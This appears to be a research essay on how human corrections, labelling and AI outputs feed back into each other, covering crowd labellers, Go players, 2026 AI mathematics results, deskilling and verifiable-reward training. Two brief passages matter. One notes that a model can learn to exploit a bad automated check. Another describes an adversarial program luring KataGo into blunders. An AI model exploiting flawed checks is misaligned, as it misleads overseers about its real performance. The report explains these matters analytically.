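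The problem disappeared when every user corrected the original robot instead of the latest one, because users then didn't see what others had taught it. But a developer who did this would lose DAgger's advantage of correcting the current model's mistakes.

Repairing the nudged corrections afterwards worked less well. Pathak and Krishna tried replacing the robot's share of each correction using the users' true preferences, which a real developer wouldn't know. When the nudges were weak, this removed about half of the excess habit, but it brought the robot's actions little or no closer to the right ones. The deleted user had also affected where the robot went, which changed the situations the other users corrected.

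Deleting bad corrections did help in a simpler case. The researchers dropped a harmful user and kept training with users who took over the controls and all preferred the other gap. The table shows how much more often the robot used the harmful user's gap than a robot that had never met that user, in percentage points:

| Harmful user's old corrections | At the start | After 2 rounds | After 4 rounds | After 8 rounds |
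|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept in the training data | 66 | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| Deleted | 66 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

This requires knowing whose corrections to delete. When one of three users was clearly harmful, a log of every correction and update identified that user in 85% to 95% of runs. With six users who only differed in their preferences, the log was poor at identifying who had taught the robot a behaviour, and no better overall than counting each user's corrections.

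The experiment traced one user's influence from the robot into other users' corrections and back into the robot. The effects were small, though, and real people are less consistent than programs. Text also has no exact equivalent of α, but a programmer who fixes one of three bugs leaves the other two in the training example.

### Labellers who ask a chatbot

A paid labeller's answer may come entirely from a machine. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, summarise texts. The researchers estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers used a language model, based on their keystrokes and a program that detects AI writing. Summarising is easy to hand to a chatbot, so the rate may be lower for other tasks.

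More recent estimates depend heavily on where researchers recruit. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin gave 250 people a short survey about drones in July and August 2025. Fewer than 10% of participants from Prolific, a recruitment site popular with researchers, appeared to have used AI for a written answer, compared with more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. Each group had about 50 people, so either figure could be off by around ten percentage points, but the gap is far too large to be chance. The researchers could not confirm who had used AI, and relied largely on signs such as copying and pasting.

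Labellers who ask a chatbot can reverse the majority preference even if they make up only 30% of the total. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, but 30% of labellers ask a chatbot that always picks B. Only 0.7 × 60% = 42% of the labels then favour A, so a reward model trained on them learns the wrong preference. Hiring more labellers doesn't help, because those who ask the same chatbot repeat its mistake, and a larger sample only makes the wrong majority look more certain.

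Discouraging AI use works to some extent. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) reports that about 30% of workers used AI on a summarising task, and that asking them not to, or making it harder by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved that share. Xu and Malkin found no AI use among the 50 Prolific participants they asked to avoid it, though few people there used it even without being asked.

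But less AI doesn't always mean better data. In the 2023 experiment, AI-assisted summaries were good but very similar, and workers asked to avoid AI left out more of the essential keywords. On Mechanical Turk, disabling copy and paste lowered the quality of the survey answers. Even a clumsy answer can give a developer information the model lacks, but only if the writer has read the question.

Researchers also seem to miss a lot of AI use. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from online workers, and 44 had noticed AI-written answers. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience. The most common clue was writing that sounded like AI, and only five of the 44 had used automatic detectors. Workers who lightly edit a chatbot's answer would be much harder to catch by style.

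None of these studies trained a model on the contaminated answers, so it is an inference that AI errors return to later models. They also looked at summaries and survey answers, not at the work of the people AI companies hire to grade their models, who may use AI more or less often.

### Labellers who see the AI's answer first

Developers sometimes give people the AI's suggested label to check, hoping this will be faster than labelling from scratch. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 people, who labelled themes, such as vaccine hesitancy, in passages from community discussions. Five people labelled each passage, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

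People who saw suggestions from GPT-4 weren't faster. In the main set of conversations, they took 66 to 79 seconds per label question, compared with 54 seconds without suggestions, although they spent some of the extra time rating the suggestions. They felt more confident in their work, and their labels moved strongly towards the model's.

When the researchers then graded the models against these labels, F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, rose by as much as 0.56. For example, suppose a model and an independent group of people agree on 60 of 100 passages. If people who see the model's answers switch to them in half of the other 40 cases, the measured agreement rises to 80%, although the model hasn't improved.

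Developers can no longer use a test graded this way to tell improvement from drift. Schroeder and colleagues could detect the false gain only because a control group had labelled the same passages without suggestions. Developers could protect their tests by setting aside some examples for people to label without AI.

Telling labellers that the suggestions came from AI made no notable difference to how helpful they found them.

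Suggestions can also improve labels. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), student annotators who saw a model's suggestions agreed more with one another and were more accurate. They rejected many of the model's mistakes, including 99 cases where it had marked an unrelated tweet as a comment on the topic. The risk is probably greater when several answers are defensible, as with the themes in a conversation, because annotators have little reason to reject a plausible suggestion.

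### Learning the AI's bias

People may pick up a model's habits even when they answer before seeing its suggestion. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed groups of 12 faces to 50 people for half a second and asked whether each group was, on average, more happy or more sad. Half the groups were more sad, but people said "more sad" 53% of the time.

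The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new groups of faces as "more sad". A network exaggerates a small bias in this way when the labels are noisy. If it can't predict how people will judge a particular group, it will be right most often by choosing the answer that is more common overall. When the researchers trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it chose that answer every time. When they trained it on correct labels with 3% switched, so that 53% were again "more sad", its bias stayed at 3%. More accurate labels therefore prevented the amplification.

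In the next stage, new participants judged 300 groups of faces. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw a partner's answer, and could then change theirs. Some had the network as a partner and some saw the answers of other people, and the researchers misled half of them about which it was. The table shows how often their initial answer was "more sad" in the first and last of six blocks, and how often they changed it when the partner disagreed:

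| Real partner | What participants were told | First block | Last block | Changed when partner disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% | 33% |
| AI | Another person | 50.5% | 55.3% | 17% |
| Other people | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% | 32% |
| Other people | Another person | 51.5% on average | No clear change | 11% |

Participants were much more willing to change an answer when they believed that the partner was an AI. Labelling suggestions as AI-generated could therefore backfire if people take the label as a reason to trust them. (A developer who records which training examples involved AI doesn't have this problem, because the labeller never needs to see the record.)

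Giving an independent first answer stops people from copying the AI on that question, but the increase in the first row shows that participants still learned the AI's bias over hundreds of questions. A labeller who works with the same model every day has far more time to learn it.

People can learn from an accurate AI in the same way. In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. An accurate program reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A program that guessed about 25 points too high raised their bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. The researchers measured these two effects as equally strong, but participants thought the biased program had influenced them less than the accurate one.

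Glickman and Sharot demonstrated most of the loop: bias passed from people to a network and back to other people. They didn't train a second network on the later answers, but it would probably have been more biased than the first. They also don't know how long the learned bias lasts.

### Could people and models lock in a false belief?

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that such a loop could leave a whole population confident in something false. Their argument is about people's beliefs, unlike the earlier equations, which model changing preferences.

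In one mathematical model, each person repeatedly measures some unknown quantity, such as how long parcels take to arrive, and tells an AI what they believe. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own belief, so they count that belief twice. The AI then learns from their new, overconfident belief.

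Whether this gets out of hand depends on

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

where N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person, and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI. A trust of 1 means giving someone else's stated evidence as much weight as your own. The product is the factor by which a piece of old evidence gains or loses weight each time it goes round the loop. If it is 0.9, old evidence fades and new measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. If it is 1.1, a measurement has 117 times its original weight after 50 trips, so errors in the earliest measurements outweigh everything people learn later. With 100 people, λ₁ and λ₂ need only be slightly above 0.1.

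This low threshold depends on the AI adding up everyone's evidence. If it averaged their beliefs instead, λ₁ would be about 1/100 and the product would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that fact-checking, and abilities the AI gains without human data, could move beliefs back towards the truth.

The researchers tested the idea in a simulation where GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people with opinions on a political or social question. It also played an expert whose views came entirely from those people. On all four questions, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the same small model played everyone, and the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the expert, so the result is weak evidence of how real people would behave.

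The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, the chatbot logs used in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Qiu and colleagues studied a year of messages from 167,062 users and measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three points where the website switched to a new version of GPT. They expected this if models trained on newer human data were narrowing people's ideas.

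The other results are mixed. Over the whole year, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. When the researchers looked at heavy users individually, variety fell after the updates in all six tests, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. Other changes at the same times may have caused the drops. People can also write about a narrower range of ideas without agreeing on a false one, and nobody checked whether the new versions had learned from these particular users. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and want trials that randomly assign people to different chatbot outputs. Lock-in is plausible, but no one has yet demonstrated it in a real population.

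### Small-language Wikipedias

AI errors can also return to training data through published text, and the danger is greatest in languages where few people can correct them. Suppose a translation developer can find only 10,000 sentences in some language, 6,000 of them on Wikipedia. If a machine wrote 3,000 of the Wikipedia sentences, it wrote 30% of the developer's training data. In a collection of a billion English sentences, 3,000 machine-written ones would make up 0.0003%. The Pew estimate of how much of the web is AI-written covers only English-language pages, so it doesn't measure this risk.

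Greenlandic Wikipedia is the clearest example. Greenlandic has about 60,000 speakers, but according to Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, a decision by Wikimedia's language committee, only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed to the site in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Contributors had used experimental Greenlandic translation programs and later tools such as Google Translate, which often produced nonsense. The committee agreed to close the site, partly because its text could misrepresent the language.

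Eurac Research's *Greenland*, which cites 2025 reporting from MIT, describes a possible loop in which a translation system learns from the few texts available in a small language, people use it to write Wikipedia articles, and those articles help train later systems. The loop is plausible, since anyone collecting text in a small language is likely to include its Wikipedia, but *Greenland* does not measure it. Stronger evidence would be an invented word that first appeared in a machine-translated article and that a translation system began to use only after training on that article.

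Larger Wikipedias have editors who can intervene when AI introduces errors. Holwerda (2026), in *"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia*, quotes a report by the news site 404 Media that editors found errors in articles that paid contributors had translated with AI. The editors introduced new policies and restricted some of those contributors.

Neither response can remove bad text from datasets that developers have already collected, and neither source reports whether later translations improved. A developer could leave suspect articles out of the training data and compare the resulting translations, but would need fluent speakers to choose which articles to exclude and to judge the results, and Greenlandic Wikipedia closed largely because it had so few fluent speakers.

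## Do people build on AI results, and do they keep the skill to do so?

To extend AI's work, people need to understand it and have a reason to share what they add. Professional Go players improved after programs overtook them, and in late 2026 mathematicians simplified and extended several AI proofs within weeks. But programmers posted less on the largest public site for coding questions after ChatGPT appeared. And after doctors at four Polish clinics began working with AI, they found fewer growths when they worked without it.

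### Go players after AlphaGo

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, a former world champion at the board game Go. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines how this affected human play, using 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The analysis covers only the first 60 moves of each game, where players seem to learn most from AI.

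The researchers measured move quality with KataGo, another superhuman program. For every move, KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after the move played and after the move it would have chosen. A smaller gap meant a better move. Average quality changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo, then rose sharply starting in 2016–2017.

They measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in the dataset had played before. That move should come later as the record of past games grows, and until 2016 it did. After that, players began to leave known sequences earlier.

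New moves also got better. Before AI, they scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than familiar moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. After AI, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11, which narrowed the gap to 0.09.

Players could have achieved some of this improvement by memorising the programs' moves, but they evidently learned something more general too. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those also improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved as well, although 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's preferred line.

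The study has no control group, because every professional could study with AI at about the same time. KataGo also evaluated the moves, so playing like a program raises a player's score almost by definition. But KataGo is much stronger than any professional, so its evaluations are still a good guide to which moves win games. The sudden change after decades of little progress is hard to explain without AI.

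The programs learned very little from the improved players. AlphaGo's first version trained on human games, but its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing itself, and KataGo learns almost entirely this way. The clearest human contribution since then came from researchers looking for weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games by luring it into blunders. Human experts could learn the method and win without a computer. Training KataGo against the attack didn't remove the underlying weakness.

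In Go, then, AI made people better and they built on what they learned, but almost nothing they added went back into the programs.

### Simpler proofs within two days

Human extensions of AI results are more likely to feed back into AI in mathematics, because people publish them and later models can read them. *Open No More* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, reports that OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts in October 2026 that solved 372 open problems. The AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given.

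Later that month, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n switches and a list of rules, each of which names three switches and a position for each. A rule is satisfied if at least one of its three switches is in the named position, and the task is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts, so each extra switch doubles the work. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. If they were right, better methods could shrink the exponent, but the work would still grow exponentially.

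The AI's method takes roughly

2^(O(n × log log n / √log n))

steps, where O hides a constant factor. The fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c works. It shrinks very slowly, though. If the hidden constant were 1, the exponent would be 0.66n for 2^100 switches and 0.13n for 2^10,000. The real algorithm is worse. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even its better version simply tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. OpenAI's paper didn't mention this threshold.

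People began contributing before the announcement. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), OpenAI asked the computer scientist Ryan Williams to lead an effort to understand and check the result. He recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, and none of them was paid. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one for release.

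Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs by 28 October, two days after the announcement. They gave up the best possible speed to make the argument easier to follow. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's version. He also mentions an extension by Bernardo Subercaseaux, who noticed that the result gives a faster way to simulate computers that are allowed to guess. Anthropic's AI also produced a separate refutation.

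A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, self-contained proof of 18 pages. In a statement quoted in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026), they credit themselves with the main ideas behind the constructions, but call ChatGPT "invaluable in exploring definitions and proof approaches" and in turning sketches into formal proofs. Contributions thus passed from AI to people and back to AI, although in the last step AI assisted with a human project. None of these accounts describes a later AI discovery that depended on one of the simpler proofs, and by early December there had been little time for one.

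Simplifying AI proofs may not remain a human job. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Gasarch reports that Fortnow asked Claude for a more readable version of another OpenAI proof and got one. Gasarch still predicts that people will read the proofs, fix them where necessary and produce enlightening versions. He notes that Lean, the program that checked many of the AI proofs, can confirm that a proof is valid but not that someone translated the theorem into Lean correctly. Szeider checked the translation for the 3-SAT result and found it correct, though its running-time bound was slightly weaker than the paper's.

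### Faster matrix multiplication

The matrix multiplication results show more exactly what people can add to an AI proof. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two n-by-n grids in the obvious way takes about n³ steps. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that any method can approach. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that it is at most 2.81, and later researchers lowered that bound to about 2.371. Many expected the true value to be 2.

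| Date in 2026 | Who | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Late September | OpenAI's AI | An exponent below 2.258 over the complex numbers |
| 2 October | OpenAI's AI | An exponent of at most 9/4, or 2.25, over the complex numbers |
| 27 October | Amir Shpilka | An explanation and an explicit algorithm |
| 30 October | Rafael Pass | A constructive proof that uses only integer arithmetic |
| October or November | Houxi Lü | A more general version of the key step |
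| October or November | Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam | The 9/4 bound over every field, and a proof that this kind of argument can't do better |
| 24 November | OpenAI's AI | A proof that no method can do better, over every field |

(A field is a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, such as the fractions.)

The October proof showed that fast algorithms exist but did not give one explicitly. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) supplied one. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) started from one lemma in OpenAI's paper, which gets three polynomial products from a single multiplication, and generalised it to c + 2 products from c multiplications.

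Suppose you want to multiply the same polynomial A by c + 1 others, P₁, P₂ and so on. Pass multiplies A by each of the c differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, where z is the polynomials' variable. He then shifts the results and adds them:

(AP₁ − zAP₂) + (zAP₂ − z²AP₃) + … = AP₁ − z^c × AP_(c+1)

Everything in the middle cancels. If c is large enough, the two remaining products don't overlap, so we can read off AP₁ directly and use the differences to get the other products one at a time. This gives one more product than the number of multiplications. The cancellation also leaves a gap between the two remaining products, which Pass uses to recover the middle part of one extra product.

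The number of products grows by a factor of 1 + 2/c, while the inputs get slightly longer. After repeating the trick in many variables and balancing the two effects, Pass can get as close as he likes to the exponent

3/2 × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10 this is 2.367, just below the old record. It falls to 2.261 with c = 100 and 2.251 with c = 1,000. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the value approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4. The original result didn't include such a simple recipe. The algorithm is still useless in practice because its hidden constants are enormous, but other researchers can now see which part they would have to improve.

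It is unclear whether the AI then built on any of this work. Its November theorem covers every field, as the result by Amanov and his colleagues does, and it proves a limit for all methods, while they had proved one for a single kind of argument. That looks like a response to their work, but the proof takes a different route, through networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. Maier (2026) traces the sequence of results in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* but doesn't say whether the AI used the outsiders' papers. Two groups could also reach similar conclusions by following the same obvious questions.

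Two outside mathematicians then noticed something OpenAI had missed in the November paper, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*: one of the paper's intermediate steps gave the first lower bound of its kind for Boolean circuits, the networks of simple logic gates that computers use. Under this bound, a circuit that tests whether all the items in a list are different must grow faster than the list. By 5 December, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) had rebuilt OpenAI's Lean proof, checked it with two separate programs, and added a formal link from the paper's networks to ordinary circuits.

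These results are unusually famous, so they attracted experts at once. Most of the other manuscripts probably won't get that much attention. OpenAI withdrew three of them, in algebraic geometry, after a sign error was found. Errors in obscure papers could easily go unnoticed for longer.

### A record that changed hands

The searches for elliptic curves of high rank are the clearest case of AI using a human method. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ − 2x + 1. A line through two of its points whose coordinates are fractions usually meets the curve at a third such point. The rank is the number of independent starting points you need to generate all the others in this way, apart from a finite number of exceptions. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

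Noam Elkies developed the main search technique in 2006. It starts with a family of curves that all have many independent points and searches for members with even more. He used it to find a curve of rank at least 28, and people took another 18 years to reach rank 29. Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* reports that Claude found curves of rank 30 and 31 in 2026. Bischoff says in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Claude beat the old record in days.

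By 17 October, people held the record again. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician's account on the social network Mathstodon, credits Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li with a curve of rank at least 32. Dujella's *Rank ≥ 32* lists 32 independent points on it, so anyone with suitable software can check the claim. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, reported in November that AI-assisted searches using Elkies's technique had raised the record from 29 to 32.

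AI built on human work in this case, but that work was twenty years old and wasn't a response to anything AI had produced. A complete loop would need one more step, such as Claude finding a curve of rank 33 using an improvement that Elkies's team had made in October. The best evidence that the improvement made the difference would be an AI with access to the October paper finding better curves than the same AI without it, using the same amount of computing.

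### Fewer public answers

AI can build on human extensions only if people keep making and sharing them. Programmers used to share much of what they knew on Stack Overflow, where one person asks a question, others answer, and anyone can read the answers later. ChatGPT answers much faster, but in private.

In *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared Stack Overflow with similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two served Russian and Chinese programmers, who had limited access to ChatGPT, and the others covered mathematics, which ChatGPT was much worse at then. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to these sites. For example, if activity on the comparison sites had fallen from 100 posts to 90, Stack Overflow would have fallen from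 100 to about 68.

The 25% estimate is probably too low, because some people in Russia and China did use ChatGPT, as did some mathematicians. Experienced and inexperienced users cut back on posting by similar amounts, and the average rating of posts didn't change significantly, so the missing posts weren't just beginners' questions or duplicates. The decline was larger for the most popular programming languages, where ChatGPT had the most training data.

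Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The Consequences of Generative AI for Online Knowledge Communities*, also found a decline at Stack Overflow but no evidence of one in Reddit's developer communities. They suggest that social ties kept people on Reddit. People who enjoy the company on a site have less reason to switch to a chatbot than people who visit only for answers.

AI companies can also learn from the private conversations that replaced public questions. A chat log records the question and often a complaint if the answer didn't work. But the user may leave without reporting the solution, and other companies and researchers can't read the log. The loss of public questions is therefore greatest for the public and for smaller developers. It also matters more for new software than for old, since past discussions don't cover bugs in a newly released library.

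### Doctors who stopped seeing as much

People may also lose the skill that makes their contributions useful. Evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

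After the introduction, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had AI. The researchers compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer:

| Period | AI used? | Examinations | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

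Without AI, detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to the markings become less attentive without them.

In the last row, doctors using AI found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier, which is a problem for this explanation. Either the doctors lost more skill than AI could make up for, or something else lowered both later rates, with and without AI. The number of examinations rose by about 74%, from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more rushed, and the patients may have differed. A better study would randomly assign some centres to start using AI later, then test all the doctors without it.

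An experiment with school students provides stronger evidence about cause. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, randomly assigned nearly a thousand students in Turkey to practise mathematics with one of two versions of GPT-4 or without AI. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that nobody could use AI for. Students with a tutor that gave teacher-designed hints and held back the answers did 127% better during practice and about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI. The experiment shows that the same model can harm learning or leave it intact, depending on how people use it. It doesn't measure how quickly experts lose their skills, because the students were learning these skills for the first time.

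### Can shared knowledge run down?

Small individual choices to rely on AI could damage what everyone knows. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024), Peterson modelled people who learn about the world either by traditional methods or from a cheaper AI that leaves out unusual ideas. Collapse isn't inevitable in the model, because people can see when unusual knowledge is valuable and seek it out. But in his default case, a 20% discount on AI leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount does.

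Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) argue in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* that AI can reduce shared knowledge by reducing people's effort to learn. When a programmer works out why her checkout page fails, she fixes her own problem and also learns something general that others can use. If AI fixes the page for her, she has no reason to make that effort, and she and others lose the general lesson. Shared knowledge also makes individual effort more productive, so when it shrinks, people try even less.

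A small calculation shows why that last link matters. Suppose a community has 100 units of knowledge. Each year a tenth of the stock goes out of date and members add 10 new units, so the total stays at 100. If AI reduces the additions by a quarter, to 7.5 units, the stock gradually falls to 75 and stays there. Now suppose instead that people add 10% of the current stock each year, because existing discoveries make new ones easier. If AI reduces this to 7.5%, the stock shrinks by 2.5% a year, halving about every 27 years without levelling off.

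In Acemoglu and his colleagues' model, collapse happens only if people's effort responds strongly to incentives and the AI's advice is accurate enough. More accurate advice helps people now but can reduce what they know later, so welfare can be highest with AI of intermediate accuracy. Better ways of collecting and sharing what people learn always raise welfare in the model and make a collapse less likely.

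Both models assume that AI makes no discoveries of its own. That is already wrong in mathematics, where OpenAI added hundreds of results to public knowledge in one night. The models are still relevant to knowledge that AI can't obtain by reasoning, such as how a new drug affects patients or what a shop's customers complain about, because someone has to observe and record what happened.

### Why did Go players improve?

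Professional Go players have to play without AI in tournaments, so they lose games and income if their skill declines. They can study by choosing a move, checking which move the program ranks highest and trying to work out why. The students with the GPT-4 tutor also had to find the answers themselves. In the Polish clinics, the AI's markings appeared while the doctors were still looking. When the doctors worked without AI, nobody told them about adenomas they had missed.

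The difference seems to depend on whether people still make their own attempt and find out how good it was. It probably doesn't depend on whether AI is better than people, since AI was far better in Go. This comparison rests on a handful of cases, and Go professionals are exceptionally motivated.

Whether people share what they learn depends on other incentives. A mathematician who publishes a simpler proof gets credit even if AI proved the theorem first, but a programmer who gets a working answer from ChatGPT gains very little by posting it on Stack Overflow. AI companies could pay for such posts or credit the writers, and would benefit if the posts improve later models.

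Mathematicians have incentives to share, but may find it harder to keep their skills. O'Donnell, Pass and Williams all learned to prove theorems before AI could do it for them. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours in 1985 on an early draft of a famous proof. He checked every step, but when his adviser asked for the intuition, he had none. He really understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it. A student today could ask AI for the intuition and the new proof, and might never do the work that taught Fortnow. Mathematics departments could follow Go's example by having students explain and extend results without AI, then compare their attempts with AI's.

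## How much of AI progress still depends on human corrections?

Human corrections can improve a product without being the main reason AI is getting better. In mathematics and coding, much of the recent improvement seems to come from training in which a program checks the model's answers. People still contribute a great deal in these fields, mostly by writing the text the model first learned from, choosing the problems and writing the tests. For tasks that no program can check, training still relies on human judgement, either directly or through a model that imitates it.

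### Loops that check themselves

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, started from random play and used no human games. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations, guided by a neural network's estimates of which moves were good and who would win. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had favored and the winner of the game. Better estimates made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

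DeepMind also trained a similar network on expert human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-play network did, but played Go worse. The self-play loop could do without people because the rules automatically decide who won each game, and winning is what the developers wanted. Few other tasks meet both conditions. Even in Go, self-play left KataGo with the weakness described earlier, which researchers had to search for.

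In January 2025, DeepSeek used a similar idea for its language model R1, first training a version called R1-Zero on problems whose answers a program could check. The model made a group of attempts at each problem, and training made the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25, before some rescaling. R1-Zero's accuracy on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. This stage of training included no worked solutions from people, although the model's pretraining had included plenty of human mathematics.

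R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand readable examples, some of which were R1-Zero outputs that people had cleaned up. These human corrections were far fewer than the roughly 800,000 examples, mostly written by models, that DeepSeek later used for fine-tuning. Other developers adopted the approach, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards got most of the field's attention in 2025 and 2026.

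### What people still supply

Like selection by users, a verified reward can only strengthen something the model already gets right occasionally. If all 16 attempts in a group fail, each one's reward equals the group average and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts will have a success in only 1.6% of its groups. If some human corrections raise its success rate to 5%, that figure rises to 56%, and the model can probably keep improving without more corrections. A few corrections could therefore be essential for starting a new skill and almost irrelevant afterwards, so their share of the training data is a poor guide to their importance.

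People also decide what counts as success, and how much this matters depends on the task:

| Task | What can check the result | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Go | The rules | Almost nothing |
| Competition mathematics | A known answer | Which problems are worth training on |
| Formal proof | A proof checker | Whether the formal statement means what they intended |
| Repairing code | Tests | Whether the tests cover what users need |
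| Replying to a customer | A person, or a model trained on people's ratings | What a good reply is |
| Choosing a research direction | Results, often months later | Nearly everything |

Tasks can move up this table when someone writes a good check. The programmer in the online shop could correct the shipping line, or she could write a test that fails whenever a large order isn't shipped free. Both contain the same fact about the shop, but the correction gives the model one example, while the test can grade any number of attempts. As models improve, people may therefore spend less time correcting outputs and more time writing checks. However, a bad check can do more damage than a bad correction, because the model can learn to exploit it over many attempts.

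Feedback loops without people are usually called *self-improvement*. In their survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) define it as a loop that runs without continuing human annotation or correction, with each round building on the results of earlier ones. They give two reasons for wanting such loops: expert labels are expensive and hard to scale, and once a model is as good as its supervisors, their feedback may no longer contain enough information to improve it.

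The second reason is less convincing for corrections than for ratings. People who wrote no code improved GPT-5's drawings by saying what was wrong with them, and someone who couldn't have found a proof may still notice a false step in it. But noticing mistakes becomes harder as the remaining ones get more subtle.

The survey's definition also allows reward models, teacher models and other outside components, as long as the loop runs automatically. So a "self-improving" model may still depend on human judgement that a reward model learned earlier. Meta found that this judgement can go out of date within months.

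Yang and colleagues also want models to evaluate their own progress, because fixed benchmarks soon become outdated and human evaluation doesn't scale. Self-evaluation would remove the outside test needed to detect drift. For example, a loop that relied on GPT-5's ratings of its own drawings would have revealed no problem.

### Human writing, selected by machines

Models also depend on a huge amount of human work other than corrections. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, and better model design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The combined factor is about 44, and data accounts for roughly two thirds of the doublings in it.

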